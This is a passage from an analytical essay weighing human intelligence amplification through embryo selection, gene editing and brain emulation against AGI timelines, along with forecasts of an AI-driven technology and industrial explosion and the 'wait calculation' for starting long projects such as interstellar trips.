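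Current scores are much weaker. Benson-Tilsen cites one that explains just over 12% of the variation in IQ, which gives a spread of 15 × √(0.12 / 2), or about 3.7 points. The last column of the table uses this figure.

| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's gain in IQ points | Gain with a 12% score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

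Even the figures in the last column are probably too high. Part of a score's predictive power across a population comes from differences between families, such as income and schooling, which don't help distinguish between sibling embryos. A round of IVF also rarely produces ten healthy embryos, and some of those transferred don't lead to a birth. A gain of a few points is plausible today, which might be worthwhile for a family but is far less than Benson-Tilsen wants.

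Each additional embryo to choose from adds less to the expected gain, so large gains require repeated selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations would add up to 65 IQ points.

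Benson-Tilsen favours a related method, in which a lab would repeatedly put cells through meiosis, the division that normally produces eggs and sperm, and keep the ones with the best scores. He estimates that, once this works in cells that keep growing in a dish, raising a genome's score to ten standard deviations above average would cost about $100,000 and take a few months. IQ would rise by less, because a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of only √0.12, or about 0.35. He rounds this down to a third, which gives a gain of 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

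His goal is seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Fifty points would take the child of average parents about halfway there, so reaching the goal would require better scores, unusually gifted parents or both.

Nobody knows whether adding up genetic effects still gives accurate predictions at such extremes. A critic in the comments on the *FAQ* pointed out that geneticists have measured small effects one at a time, and that it would be a grave error to assume thousands of them still add up, without side effects, in one child. Benson-Tilsen partly agrees, and expects safety to limit the method to a few standard deviations on any trait, because going too far could cause health problems, for instance from too big a brain or too high a metabolism.

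### Lab-made eggs and edited embryos

Repeated selection depends on making eggs and sperm in the laboratory. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown entirely from stem cells. The work is much less advanced in people. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made 82 egg-like cells that they could fertilise. About 9% of these developed for six days, and all had abnormal chromosomes.

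Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is the cell's epigenomic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. An embryo can't develop normally unless the egg and sperm carry particular patterns of these marks. Researchers don't fully know what the right patterns are or how to produce them.

Embryo editing has made more visible progress. The older technique, CRISPR, cuts the DNA and relies on the embryo to repair it. In the New York Times, Zimmer (2026) describes an attempt to repair the EYS gene that failed in about half the embryos. Some lost long stretches of DNA and others a whole chromosome. Base editing, which David Liu's group at Harvard developed in 2016, changes a single letter of DNA without that kind of cut. Teams at Columbia and Cambridge reported using it on human embryos in 2026. The Washington Post's *DNA editing of human embryos reignites debate over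 designer babies* calls this a big step up in accuracy but says the studies found unsolved safety problems.

The gene-editing teams want to prevent disease, often by correcting one gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so raising it by editing would require a great many changes without a mistake. Editing also requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence, while selection can use markers that sit near them on the chromosome.

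Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States and, according to the University of Cambridge, would not be permissible in Britain. Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui started such pregnancies in 2018, and three edited children were born. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, he spent three years in prison.

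A few companies hope the law will change. Cathy Tie, the head of Origin Genomics, told NPR that she wants to collect enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban, and that her company is interested only in healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doesn't believe that such companies will stop at disease. The industry is fragile. Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

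Benson-Tilsen expects demand for healthy children to fund most of the technology he wants for amplifying intelligence, since both need nearly the same tools. That funding prediction seems sound, but it also means the timetable depends on medical regulators, and AI gives them no reason to hurry.

### Changing adults and copying brains

Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives an optimistic upper limit of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Even half of that gain in a working scientist would exceed anything embryo selection can achieve today.

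The obstacles are correspondingly large. The editing molecules would have to get into a large share of the brain's cells. Researchers are looking at ways to get genes into the brain without surgery, such as using ultrasound to open the barrier between blood and brain. The molecules also sometimes damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and by adulthood the brain has already pruned connections it might have kept.

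The experiments would also be slow. A volunteer might need a year or more after treatment to develop new ways of thinking, and that year would produce one data point. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it makes people better at philosophy. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects adult methods to take decades unless somebody funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He says he would probably drop his own work to join such a project. He expects little from most of the cheaper suggestions, such as brain training and better sleep.

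Whole brain emulation has no obvious limit on how much it could amplify people. A brain running on a computer could run faster as hardware improved, and its owners could copy it, test changes on the copies and keep the changes that worked. It is the only route by which people, or something descended from them, could keep improving as fast as machines.

It is also the furthest off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out how the neurons behave. According to Benson-Tilsen, scientists have some understanding of what happens in a neuron within a second, but very little of the processes lasting more than about five seconds, which thinking also requires.

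Partial success at brain emulation could backfire. If researchers learned how the cortex learns before they could copy a particular person, anyone could use that knowledge to build AI that isn't a copy of a human. A badly copied brain might also have distorted values, because the deeper structures that shape what people care about are among the hardest to model. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thought emulation was a promising project to give to an early, trustworthy AGI. That may be right, but AI would then be ahead before anyone had been emulated.

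### The twenty years it takes to grow up

The strong methods don't exist yet, and even a child conceived through IVF in 2027 wouldn't turn 20 until 2047 or 2048. *We have to Upgrade* guessed that people needed about 15 years to upgrade themselves but had about 6 before they lost control of AI. Several readers thought the 15 years far too optimistic. One of them had left a neuroscience PhD after concluding that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away.

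Benson-Tilsen's answer is the hazard calculation described earlier, in which work done now brings a rescue forward from year 50 to year 40. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived is 12.9% after 40 years and 7.7% after 50, so the work raises the chance that the rescue comes before AGI by about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, the gain is about 1 percentage point.

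Most of the loss comes before year 40. At an annual hazard rate of 5%, AGI arrives before then in 87% of cases, and amplification doesn't help in those cases. Earlier amplification is therefore worth much more, as the last column shows.

| Hazard rate per year | Gain from moving the rescue from year 50 to 40 | Gain from moving it from year 35 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2 points | 11.1 points |
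| 10% | 1.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 20% | 0.01 points | 0.3 points |

A rescue in year 25 would require very strongly amplified children to be born within about five years, and nothing about the current technology makes that likely.

A constant hazard may not be the right assumption either. Many people who expect AGI soon think that today's methods will either get there within about ten years or turn out to lack something important. Suppose there is a 50% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and that if it hasn't come by then the hazard falls to 2% a year. Moving the rescue from year 50 to year 40 then gains

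0.5 × (0.98^30 − 0.98^40) ≈ 5 points,

which is as much as at a constant 5%. Even with a 90% chance of AGI in the first ten years, the gain is still 1 point. So the objection that AI is close defeats reprogenetics only if you are nearly certain of it, or if you think the danger will stay high every year until it arrives.

All these figures assume that amplified people would make the world safe and that AGI would otherwise be a catastrophe. If amplified people have only a one in five chance of succeeding, 5 percentage points become 1. If AGI would have turned out well half the time anyway, that 1 becomes a half. The figures also leave out the possibility that cleverer people would build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen's case still holds after moderate discounts because he is weighing small percentages against the death of everyone. But it justifies only spending some money on a neglected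 long shot, not expecting the children to arrive in time.

The same arithmetic makes a pause in AI development more attractive. He notes in the *FAQ* that if amplification is the only way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth exactly as much as extending a pause by a year. The former neuroscientist thought the extra year of pause would take less effort to achieve, and had switched to working on that.

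AGI might also arrive without making people irrelevant at once. Another commenter on the *FAQ* expects AI in the early 2030s that can build its own successor but acquires really new skills only at the slow pace of training new models. People might then remain faster than AI at basic research for years. In that case, the arrival of AGI would be the wrong date to use in the calculation.

### What would show whether people can stay in the lead

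A one-off gain in human ability only delays the point at which an AI that keeps improving overtakes people. If AI's ability doubles every T months, making people m times as capable delays that point by T × log₂(m) months. With T at three months, the recent doubling time for the length of the tasks AI can complete, making people ten times as capable would delay it by about ten months. Task length is a crude measure of ability, but the same formula applies to a slower measure, with a larger T. To stay ahead permanently, people would have to keep improving as fast as AI or stop AI from improving.

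Companies could already run the most informative test, which is to give the same open-ended research problems to AI alone, to people alone and to mixed teams, and to repeat this with every new model. If the teams' advantage over AI alone shrinks steadily, as it did in chess, the trend would give some idea of how long people will keep improving on what AI can do alone. If the advantage lasts on problems where somebody has to decide what is worth finding out, the chess comparison is misleading and human judgment will stay useful for longer.

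An implant would need a trial that measured how well healthy volunteers reason with it. The comparison group should use the same software through an ordinary screen and microphone, because otherwise the trial would mostly measure the software's effect. Recordings of silent speech could also show whether people form thoughts much faster than 10 bits a second, as Musk's plan requires.

In reprogenetics, geneticists can already check how well their genetic scores identify the more intelligent of two adult siblings, which would settle how useful embryo selection is today. No one can know whether a child with a score far beyond anyone alive would be a genius until such children are tested, in the 2040s at the earliest.

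## Whether superhuman minds would quickly remake the world

A singularity requires civilisation to change, so superhuman minds, whether artificial or amplified, would have to turn their ideas into things that people make and use, such as power stations and tested drugs. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this would happen quickly. AI would make research labour abundant, which would produce a technology explosion. The new technology would include capable robots, so industry could grow without waiting for human workers.

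### A century in a decade

Their argument starts with how fast research labour could grow. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, a growth rate 600 times the human one. This hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of it. But once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which they think is likely within two decades, the total will grow at nearly AI's rate.

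Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs then stop growing, software advances don't speed up further software research, and other trends slow down. Even so, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

They estimate how research effort affects technology with the growth equation from the intelligence explosion debate, with A now standing for technology in the whole economy. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so r is only about 0.31. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.25% a year, or 3.5-fold over a century. To fit that century of progress into a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year as ideas got harder to find. The total increase would be roughly 600-fold, far less than in even the conservative scenario.

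Research also needs laboratories and equipment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which thinking accounts for 70% of research effort and physical inputs, which don't grow, account for the rest. A more pessimistic version, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell, assumes that AI researchers first do the work that many can do at once. The remaining work is mostly waiting for experiments, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress would fit into a decade in each version. Its figures are slightly lower than the paper's because they come from solving the equations exactly.

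| Yearly growth in research effort | Only thinking matters | Laboratories don't grow | Mostly waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 81 years | 47 years | 36 years |
| Fivefold (conservative) | 280 years | 170 years | 70 years |
| 25-fold (aggressive) | 660 years | 430 years | 130 years |

In the last column, the conservative scenario yields 70 years of progress in ten, which is short of a century even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear on these assumptions. Even so, progress at that rate would be an enormous shock.

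They also overstate their margin for error. To allow for physical constraints, they raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold and compare it with a conservative scenario of ten billion-fold growth. Their own table gives ten million-fold for that scenario, so the margin is a factor of a thousand, not a million.

A "century of progress" is also an average across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the forecast could come true even if medicine stood still, provided mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough to make up for it. This makes the forecast easier to fulfil but a weaker claim about civilisation. People whose hospitals, houses and power supply had barely changed would probably not think they had lived through a century of progress. Fields that become very productive can also shrink as a share of the economy, as American farming did,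 which would reduce their weight in any average.

### Factories that build factories

The industrial explosion would close part of this gap. Today, extra machines eventually need extra people to run them, so a country can't grow explosively just by adding machines. If AI and robots could do nearly all skilled work, they could mine the materials, make the parts and build the next factories themselves. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models of this and conclude that self-replicating machines would have dramatic effects even if nobody automated research.

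MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and use three quarters of their capacity to do so. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. They also calculate how quickly a $100,000 humanoid robot would pay for itself by replacing workers who earn $50,000 a year. Because it would work around the clock, it would do the work of about five of them and pay for itself in less than six months, even after electricity and repairs.

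That calculation values the robot's work at today's wages. The first robots' work might be worth that much, but the hundred-millionth robot would compete with all the others, so its work would probably be worth less. The calculation also assumes that a robot can do the job as well as the worker, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the general-purpose robots of 2025 as about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They expect better AI to solve the problem of controlling the robots' movements, and mass production to cut costs by around 20% with each doubling of the number built, as happened with solar panels.

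They see little prospect of materials or energy running out early. Solar panels covering 2% of the oceans would supply about a hundred times the energy people use now. With today's designs, though, those panels would need some 20 billion tons of copper, about three times the world's known and estimated resources. They answer that better technology could extract copper from poorer rock or replace it. That may well be true, but someone would have to develop the method and build the mines before making the panels, and the slowest of these steps would limit how fast panel production could grow.

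### When growth feeds on itself

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, calculate how much automation would make growth explosive. In their model, AI workers improve the chips and software that supply more AI workers (a technological loop), and higher output pays for more chips and research (an economic loop). Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

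A rough sum, much simpler than their model, shows how the loops combine. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector and the effective number of AI workers doubles. Research effort then rises by f doublings, so if f is 10%, it rises by a tenth of a doubling, or about 7%. The historical record for chips gives an r of about 5, so chips improve by 5f doublings. Software, with r at 1.4, improves by 1.4f. The extra output, once people reinvest it, buys about f doublings more chips. One doubling of AI workers therefore leads to

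5f + 1.4f + f = 7.4f

further doublings. This is more than one, and growth explodes, if f is above about 13.5%. The full model puts the threshold at 13%, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short account for general readers. Such close agreement is partly luck, but the sum shows why so little automation can be enough. Two thirds of the feedback comes from chips, and it assumes that they keep improving as readily as they did in the past. In the full model, too, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

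In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and output reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. Software contributes roughly 1.4, chips 0.25 and reinvestment 0.05, for a total of 1.7, which is above the threshold of 1. So the result depends mostly on the returns to software research, which remain very uncertain. The rest of the economy matters most if those returns are a little too low to reach the threshold alone, because with help from chips and reinvestment, an r of 0.7 for software would be enough. But if the total were only just above the threshold, the singularity might take many decades to arrive.

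The more doubtful assumption is about how AI and human work combine. In the basic model, multiplying the number of AI workers by a given factor always raises output by the same proportion, however few people do the remaining tasks. If AI does 5% of a hospital's tasks, such as paperwork, a million times as many AI workers would have the same effect as doubling the whole staff. It is hard to see how that much extra work on paperwork could make up for losing half the nurses.

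Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important in the economics of AI. If the human tasks hold everything else back, each additional AI worker adds less and growth trails off. Fast enough automation could still overcome this. But the six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out, and they call their result "a statement about possibility". One of them, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia. Their model shifts the disagreement to the more useful question of how quickly AI can take over the work of laboratories, building sites and hospitals.

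### What more thinking can't hurry

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant thinking to make scarce experiments much more productive. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing one experiment, learn more from old data, and replace some tests with simulations. This would help a great deal, but choosing better experiments can only help so much. If one in twenty of the ideas a laboratory tests is right, perfect selection would give it twenty times as many successes from the same number of tests. To improve further, the laboratory would have to run more tests or find more valuable ideas.

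Some results take time, no matter how many tests a laboratory runs side by side. If doctors need to know whether a treatment prevents relapse for five years, they must follow patients for five years or accept a substitute measure. AI might find a good substitute, but somebody would first have to check it against real patients' outcomes. Construction is a little more flexible. A power station or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months.

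Regulators and the public add delays that people could choose to shorten. In the United States, advisers met to review the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that competition would push countries to drop such rules, since a country that allowed the fastest growth would soon have most of the world's industry. That argument is stronger for factory permits than for medical trials, which need volunteers who understand and accept the risk. Even without permits, building a factory would involve physical delays, such as waiting for concrete to set.

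Slow decisions are also a danger if technology speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. On that timescale, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also compare it to technology developing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to consent to changes they had barely had time to hear about. AI advisers might help, but voters and legislatures would still have to read the advice and agree.

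### Theorems and experiments in 2026

Progress in 2026 varied greatly by field and was fastest in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that leading AI systems have become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and that this has no precedent in the history of science. The closest comparison may be with professional Go players after the computer program AlphaGo outplayed them. But Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines get, whereas a theorem stays proved once a person or a machine has proved it.

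Many of AI's solutions to maths problems took little computing. In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers with solutions to 372 problems, out of 4,000 it had given its agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that an average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of code long. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with proof-checking programs the next day.

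Even mathematics has a slow step if people are to understand the results. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that OpenAI's papers will use up the limited attention this requires. They go too far in calling the papers "dead logical artifacts", since anyone can build on a proof that a computer has checked. But they are right that people will take years to get through the papers.

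In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He adds that progress in mathematics eventually leads to advances in the rest of technology, and he has no doubt that some of the new ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. He also mentions that people could leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Limited human attention would then no longer slow mathematics, but engineers or robots would still have to build the applications.

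Experimental science, by contrast, had no shortage of ideas. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, says the difficulty is shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. AI can generate thousands of ideas, but a laboratory can't test them all.

A spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders fits this picture. According to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but just 1% saw it in the wet lab, where scientists handle cells and chemicals. Companies are trying to change this. In March, Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service that lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get a price for running it on automated equipment. Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots handle liquids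 and collect data around the clock.

More papers don't necessarily mean more progress either. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a *Nature* study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics under study shrinks by nearly 5%. Ambitious scientists may be more likely to take up AI, so the threefold difference doesn't show how much AI adds. The narrower range of topics is still a reason not to measure scientific progress by the number of papers.

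### How far the contrast extends to stronger AI

When AI speeds up one stage of research, work can pile up at the next. Today's AI mostly helps scientists read, write, analyse and think of hypotheses, so you would expect untested ideas to pile up whether a technology explosion has just begun or never comes. Such a backlog is therefore little guide to what happens when AI can do the next stage too. Stronger systems might choose better hypotheses and run the laboratory themselves, which would reduce the human part of the work and much of the delay that comes with it.

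AI models' progress in mathematics is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from their weak results in other fields. Only a few years ago, people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. The 1% figure for the wet lab could become outdated just as quickly, particularly if the robots improve.

The main uncertainty is how well AI's mathematical ability carries over to other work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be true. A drug also has a definite test, but it takes years and costs a great deal, so an AI can't practise on it thousands of times a day.

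Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* arranges the sciences on a scale from deduction to experiment. Theoretical computer science comes right after mathematics and has already seen a run of major results. Physics is closer to the experimental end because only experiments can decide between theories that both make sense. On this view, greater intelligence would move AI along the scale, but more and more slowly as experiments took longer to produce results. The evidence from 2026 fits the scale well.

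### Signs that the physical world is speeding up

More theorems, papers and code would be weak evidence that civilisation was changing, because all of them can multiply while everything else stays the same. Share prices are also a poor guide. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that powerful AI could raise both expected profits, which push share prices up, and interest rates, which push them down.

A better sign of rapid change would be a shrinking backlog of untested ideas in experimental science, even as AI produced more hypotheses than ever. In medicine, the time from a new idea to an approved treatment would have to fall sharply across many diseases. In software, releases and use would have to grow about as fast as the amount of code written. If these delays stayed the same while AI became far more capable, the evidence for slow change would be much stronger than it is now.

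The industrial explosion would be easier to recognise. The human labour needed to build a robot or a factory would fall towards zero, and construction times would drop well below Tesla's ten months. An industrial base that doubled every two and a half years would grow by about 32% a year, which would be obvious in figures for electricity, steel and copper. Davidson and colleagues would watch the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector, the returns to research, and labour's share of income, all of which economists can measure.

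MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a test, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, of how gradual such a transition would be. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Since output now takes more than twenty years to double, even the four-year doubling would be unprecedented. It would also be a late sign, because a new industry can double many times before it grows large enough to affect the world total. Robots and factories that build more of themselves with hardly any human labour would be a much earlier sign.

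## When to start a long project if better tools are coming

If tools keep improving, a project that starts later may finish sooner. A wait calculation works out whether it would. For example, a trip to another star takes so long that people at home could build a much faster ship while the first one is still on its way. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later already live there.

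### The best time to leave

Suppose a star is at distance d, today's ships travel at speed v₀, and speed grows exponentially at rate g. A ship that leaves after t years of waiting needs d / (v₀e^(gt)) years for the trip. The total time from now until it arrives is

T(t) = t + d / (v₀e^(gt)).

Waiting longer raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

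dT/dt = 1 − g × d / (v₀e^(gt)) = 0.

The fraction in this equation is the length of the trip, so the best time to leave is when the trip would take 1/g years.

You can get the same answer without calculus. Another year of waiting shortens the trip by about g times its duration. If speeds grow by 1% a year, waiting a year shortens a 500-year trip by five years. Once the trip is down to 100 years, waiting a year saves only one year, so you gain nothing, and waiting any longer makes you arrive later.

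The distance and today's speed don't affect how long the best trip takes. They only affect how long you have to wait for it, which is

t* = (1/g) × ln(g × τ₀),

where τ₀ is the time the trip would take today. If that is already less than 1/g years, you should leave at once.

### How fast speed grows

In *Interstellar Travel* (2006), Andrew Kennedy applied this reasoning to a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. He started from a ship that would take 12,000 years to get there, travelling at about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe as it crossed Pluto's orbit. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his answer that if growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the trip would then take 145 years.

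The trip takes 144 years, twice the 72 or so given by 1/g at 1.4%, because Kennedy's 1.4% is the growth rate of the power available for travel. Kennedy (2013) makes this explicit. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so doubling the speed takes four times the energy. If power grows by 1.4% a year, speed therefore grows by only about 0.7%. *Energy Considerations of Hypothetical Space Drives* (Millis, 2007) finds the same square law for an idealised drive that needs no propellant. A rocket also has to accelerate its fuel, so Kennedy's conversion is optimistic for rockets.

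The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The table applies the formula to Kennedy's 12,000-year trip, and its last row uses a higher growth rate estimated by the astrophysicist René Heller.

| Yearly growth in speed | Wait before leaving | Trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (Kennedy) | 636 years | 144 years | 780 years |
| 1.4% | 368 years | 72 years | 440 years |
| 4.72% (Heller) | 137 years | 22 years | 159 years |

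The exact date matters much less. In Kennedy's case, leaving 50 years too early or too late delays arrival by only about eight to ten years. When he repeated the calculation in 2013 with a ship a tenth as fast, the wait grew to about 967 years, but the trip still took 144 years.

*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) estimates the growth rate of speed, g, from 211 years of speed records. It draws a line from an 1804 steam locomotive, which moved at about one metre a second, to the Voyager 1 probe, which was leaving the solar system at 17,000 metres a second in 2015. On this line, speed doubles every 15 years, so 1/g is about 22 years. Once a ship can reach a star in less time than that, there is no reason to wait for a faster one. Reaching Alpha Centauri in 22 years would take about a fifth of the speed of light, which Breakthrough Starshot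 proposed to reach by using lasers to push sails that weigh a few grams.

Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), a blog post on Heller's paper, found serious problems with the line. Horses were already faster than the locomotive. Voyager 1 launched in 1977, so its speed belongs near that date, and one reader saw no support for exponential growth in the forty years since. Ending the line in 1977 gives growth of about 5.8% a year until then and roughly none afterwards. Heller didn't claim that the trend would continue, and he warned that small changes in the growth rate dramatically affect the results. His threshold of 22 years is correct if speed grows by 4.72% a year, but there isn't much reason to think it does.

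Kennedy had used historical examples to defend the assumption of steady growth. *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006), on the blog Centauri Dreams, summarises them. One is the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of Europe's people. Population didn't recover until about 1600, but by then Europeans had reached America, sailed around the world and developed banking on credit. Paul Gilster, who writes the blog and trained as a medievalist, found this optimism hard to accept. Recovery from past disasters is some evidence that growth is resilient, but a 780-year calculation depends on the average growth rate staying the same throughout.

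### Long computations

The same rule applies to computing, where growth has been much faster. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g about 26 months. Starting now gives the earliest finish unless the calculation would take longer than that on today's computer, in which case it finishes earlier if you delay buying the computer.

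The paper gives the example of a job that would take 41.2 months if started immediately. If you wait a year to buy a computer, the job takes 26 months and you finish about three months earlier. With a 40-month job, you could wait 25 months and finish at about the same time as someone who had worked throughout. The arithmetic is sound, though the paper is partly a joke and its authors say they wrote it in two days.

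The assumed growth rate again proved to be the weak point. According to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020), easy improvements in computing began to end around the turn of the millennium, just after the paper appeared. If computing power per dollar took four years to double instead of 18 months, the threshold would rise from 26 months to almost six years. In that case, anyone who had put off a three-year job because of the old trend would have lost time.

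AI training is a current example. Chan and colleagues used a pace at which better software halves the computing power needed to train a model every 4.5 months. If that pace continues, a developer with a fixed set of computers would finish sooner by delaying the start of any run that would take more than about 6.5 months. The largest runs last three months or more, which fits this rule, although companies have other reasons to keep them short.

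Waiting for better tools works only if other people don't wait too. A commenter at Centauri Dreams spent a year running a computation on a $100,000 machine in 1982, and later found that his $400 home computer could do it in less than two hours. He could have waited because other people were building the computers. If every buyer had waited, the sales that paid for faster machines would have collapsed. A single laboratory can reasonably assume that its own choice won't affect how fast tools improve, but a whole civilisation that waits for better starships may stop doing the work that would produce them.

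Another commenter objected that nobody can decide to wait for centuries. People not yet born will decide for themselves when to launch, so for anyone alive today a plan to leave in 635 years is the same as a plan to do nothing. Kennedy joined the discussion to say that most of the others had missed his point. He was thinking of rival groups racing to settle the same planet, where the group that leaves at the wrong time arrives last.

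### A jump at an unknown date

A singularity would depart from the steady growth these calculations assume. The rule compares one more year of waiting with the time that year saves at the current growth rate, so it doesn't account for sudden improvements further ahead. Suppose a trip would take 20 years and speeds grow by 4.72% a year. Under the rule, you should leave now. But if somebody invents a new engine ten years from now that cuts the trip to five years, you would arrive five years sooner by waiting for it.

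The better tool may also come from a different field. Centauri Dreams describes Bernhard Kellermann's novel *The Tunnel*, in which crews spend 24 years digging a railway tunnel under the Atlantic. The train crosses in 24 hours, compared with a week by liner, but by the time it runs, aircraft are faster and hardly anyone wants to use the tunnel. The engineers could have perfectly forecast how fast digging machines would improve and still not foreseen the competition from aircraft.

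In 2006 Kennedy argued that it would be irrational for travellers to delay a departure in the hope of a breakthrough, because overall growth is the sum of progress in many fields and a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the total suddenly. Starshot is a reason to doubt his argument. If it had worked as planned by 2040, a single new method would have put a probe about 150 years ahead of Heller's curve, although only for a very small payload.

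Kennedy (2013) considered the singularity in *The Wait Calculation* and thought accelerating growth would strengthen the incentive to wait. If power grows by 2% a year instead of 1.4%, the best trip in his example takes 100 years instead of 144, and mistakes in timing do proportionally more harm. His argument is convincing as long as growth accelerates along a known curve. As the growth rate rises, only shorter trips are worth starting, so people could wait until ships approach the speed of light and can't get much faster. But if the improvement comes as a jump at an unknown time, there is no minimum arrival time to calculate.

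The choice is quite different if tools stay as they are until some unknown date, when new ones arrive that can finish the project almost immediately. Waiting doesn't bring that date any closer. If you can drop your own work and use the new tools when they come, starting now can't make you finish later than waiting would. The risk is that you spend a lot of money on work that turns out to be unnecessary.

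### A thirty-year project

Take a project that needs 30 years, costs one unit a year and is useless until it is finished, such as a flood barrier. Assume a 5% chance each year that better tools overtake it. (The 5% is only for illustration, and choosing a realistic figure is harder.) The chance of finishing first is

0.95^30 ≈ 21%.

You certainly pay for the first year. You pay for the second with probability 0.95, for the third with probability 0.95², and so on. The expected spending is

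1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^29 = (1 − 0.95^30) / 0.05 ≈ 15.7 units.

On average, about 9.3 of those units go into a barrier that the new tools overtake.

If the city waits for the new tools, it will have a barrier after 20 years on average. If it starts now, the average falls to 15.7 years, because the barrier will come from either its own work or the new tools, whichever is first. The city therefore pays 15.7 units to have the barrier 4.3 years earlier, or about 3.7 units for each year gained. It should start now if floods cost it ten units a year, but wait if they cost one.

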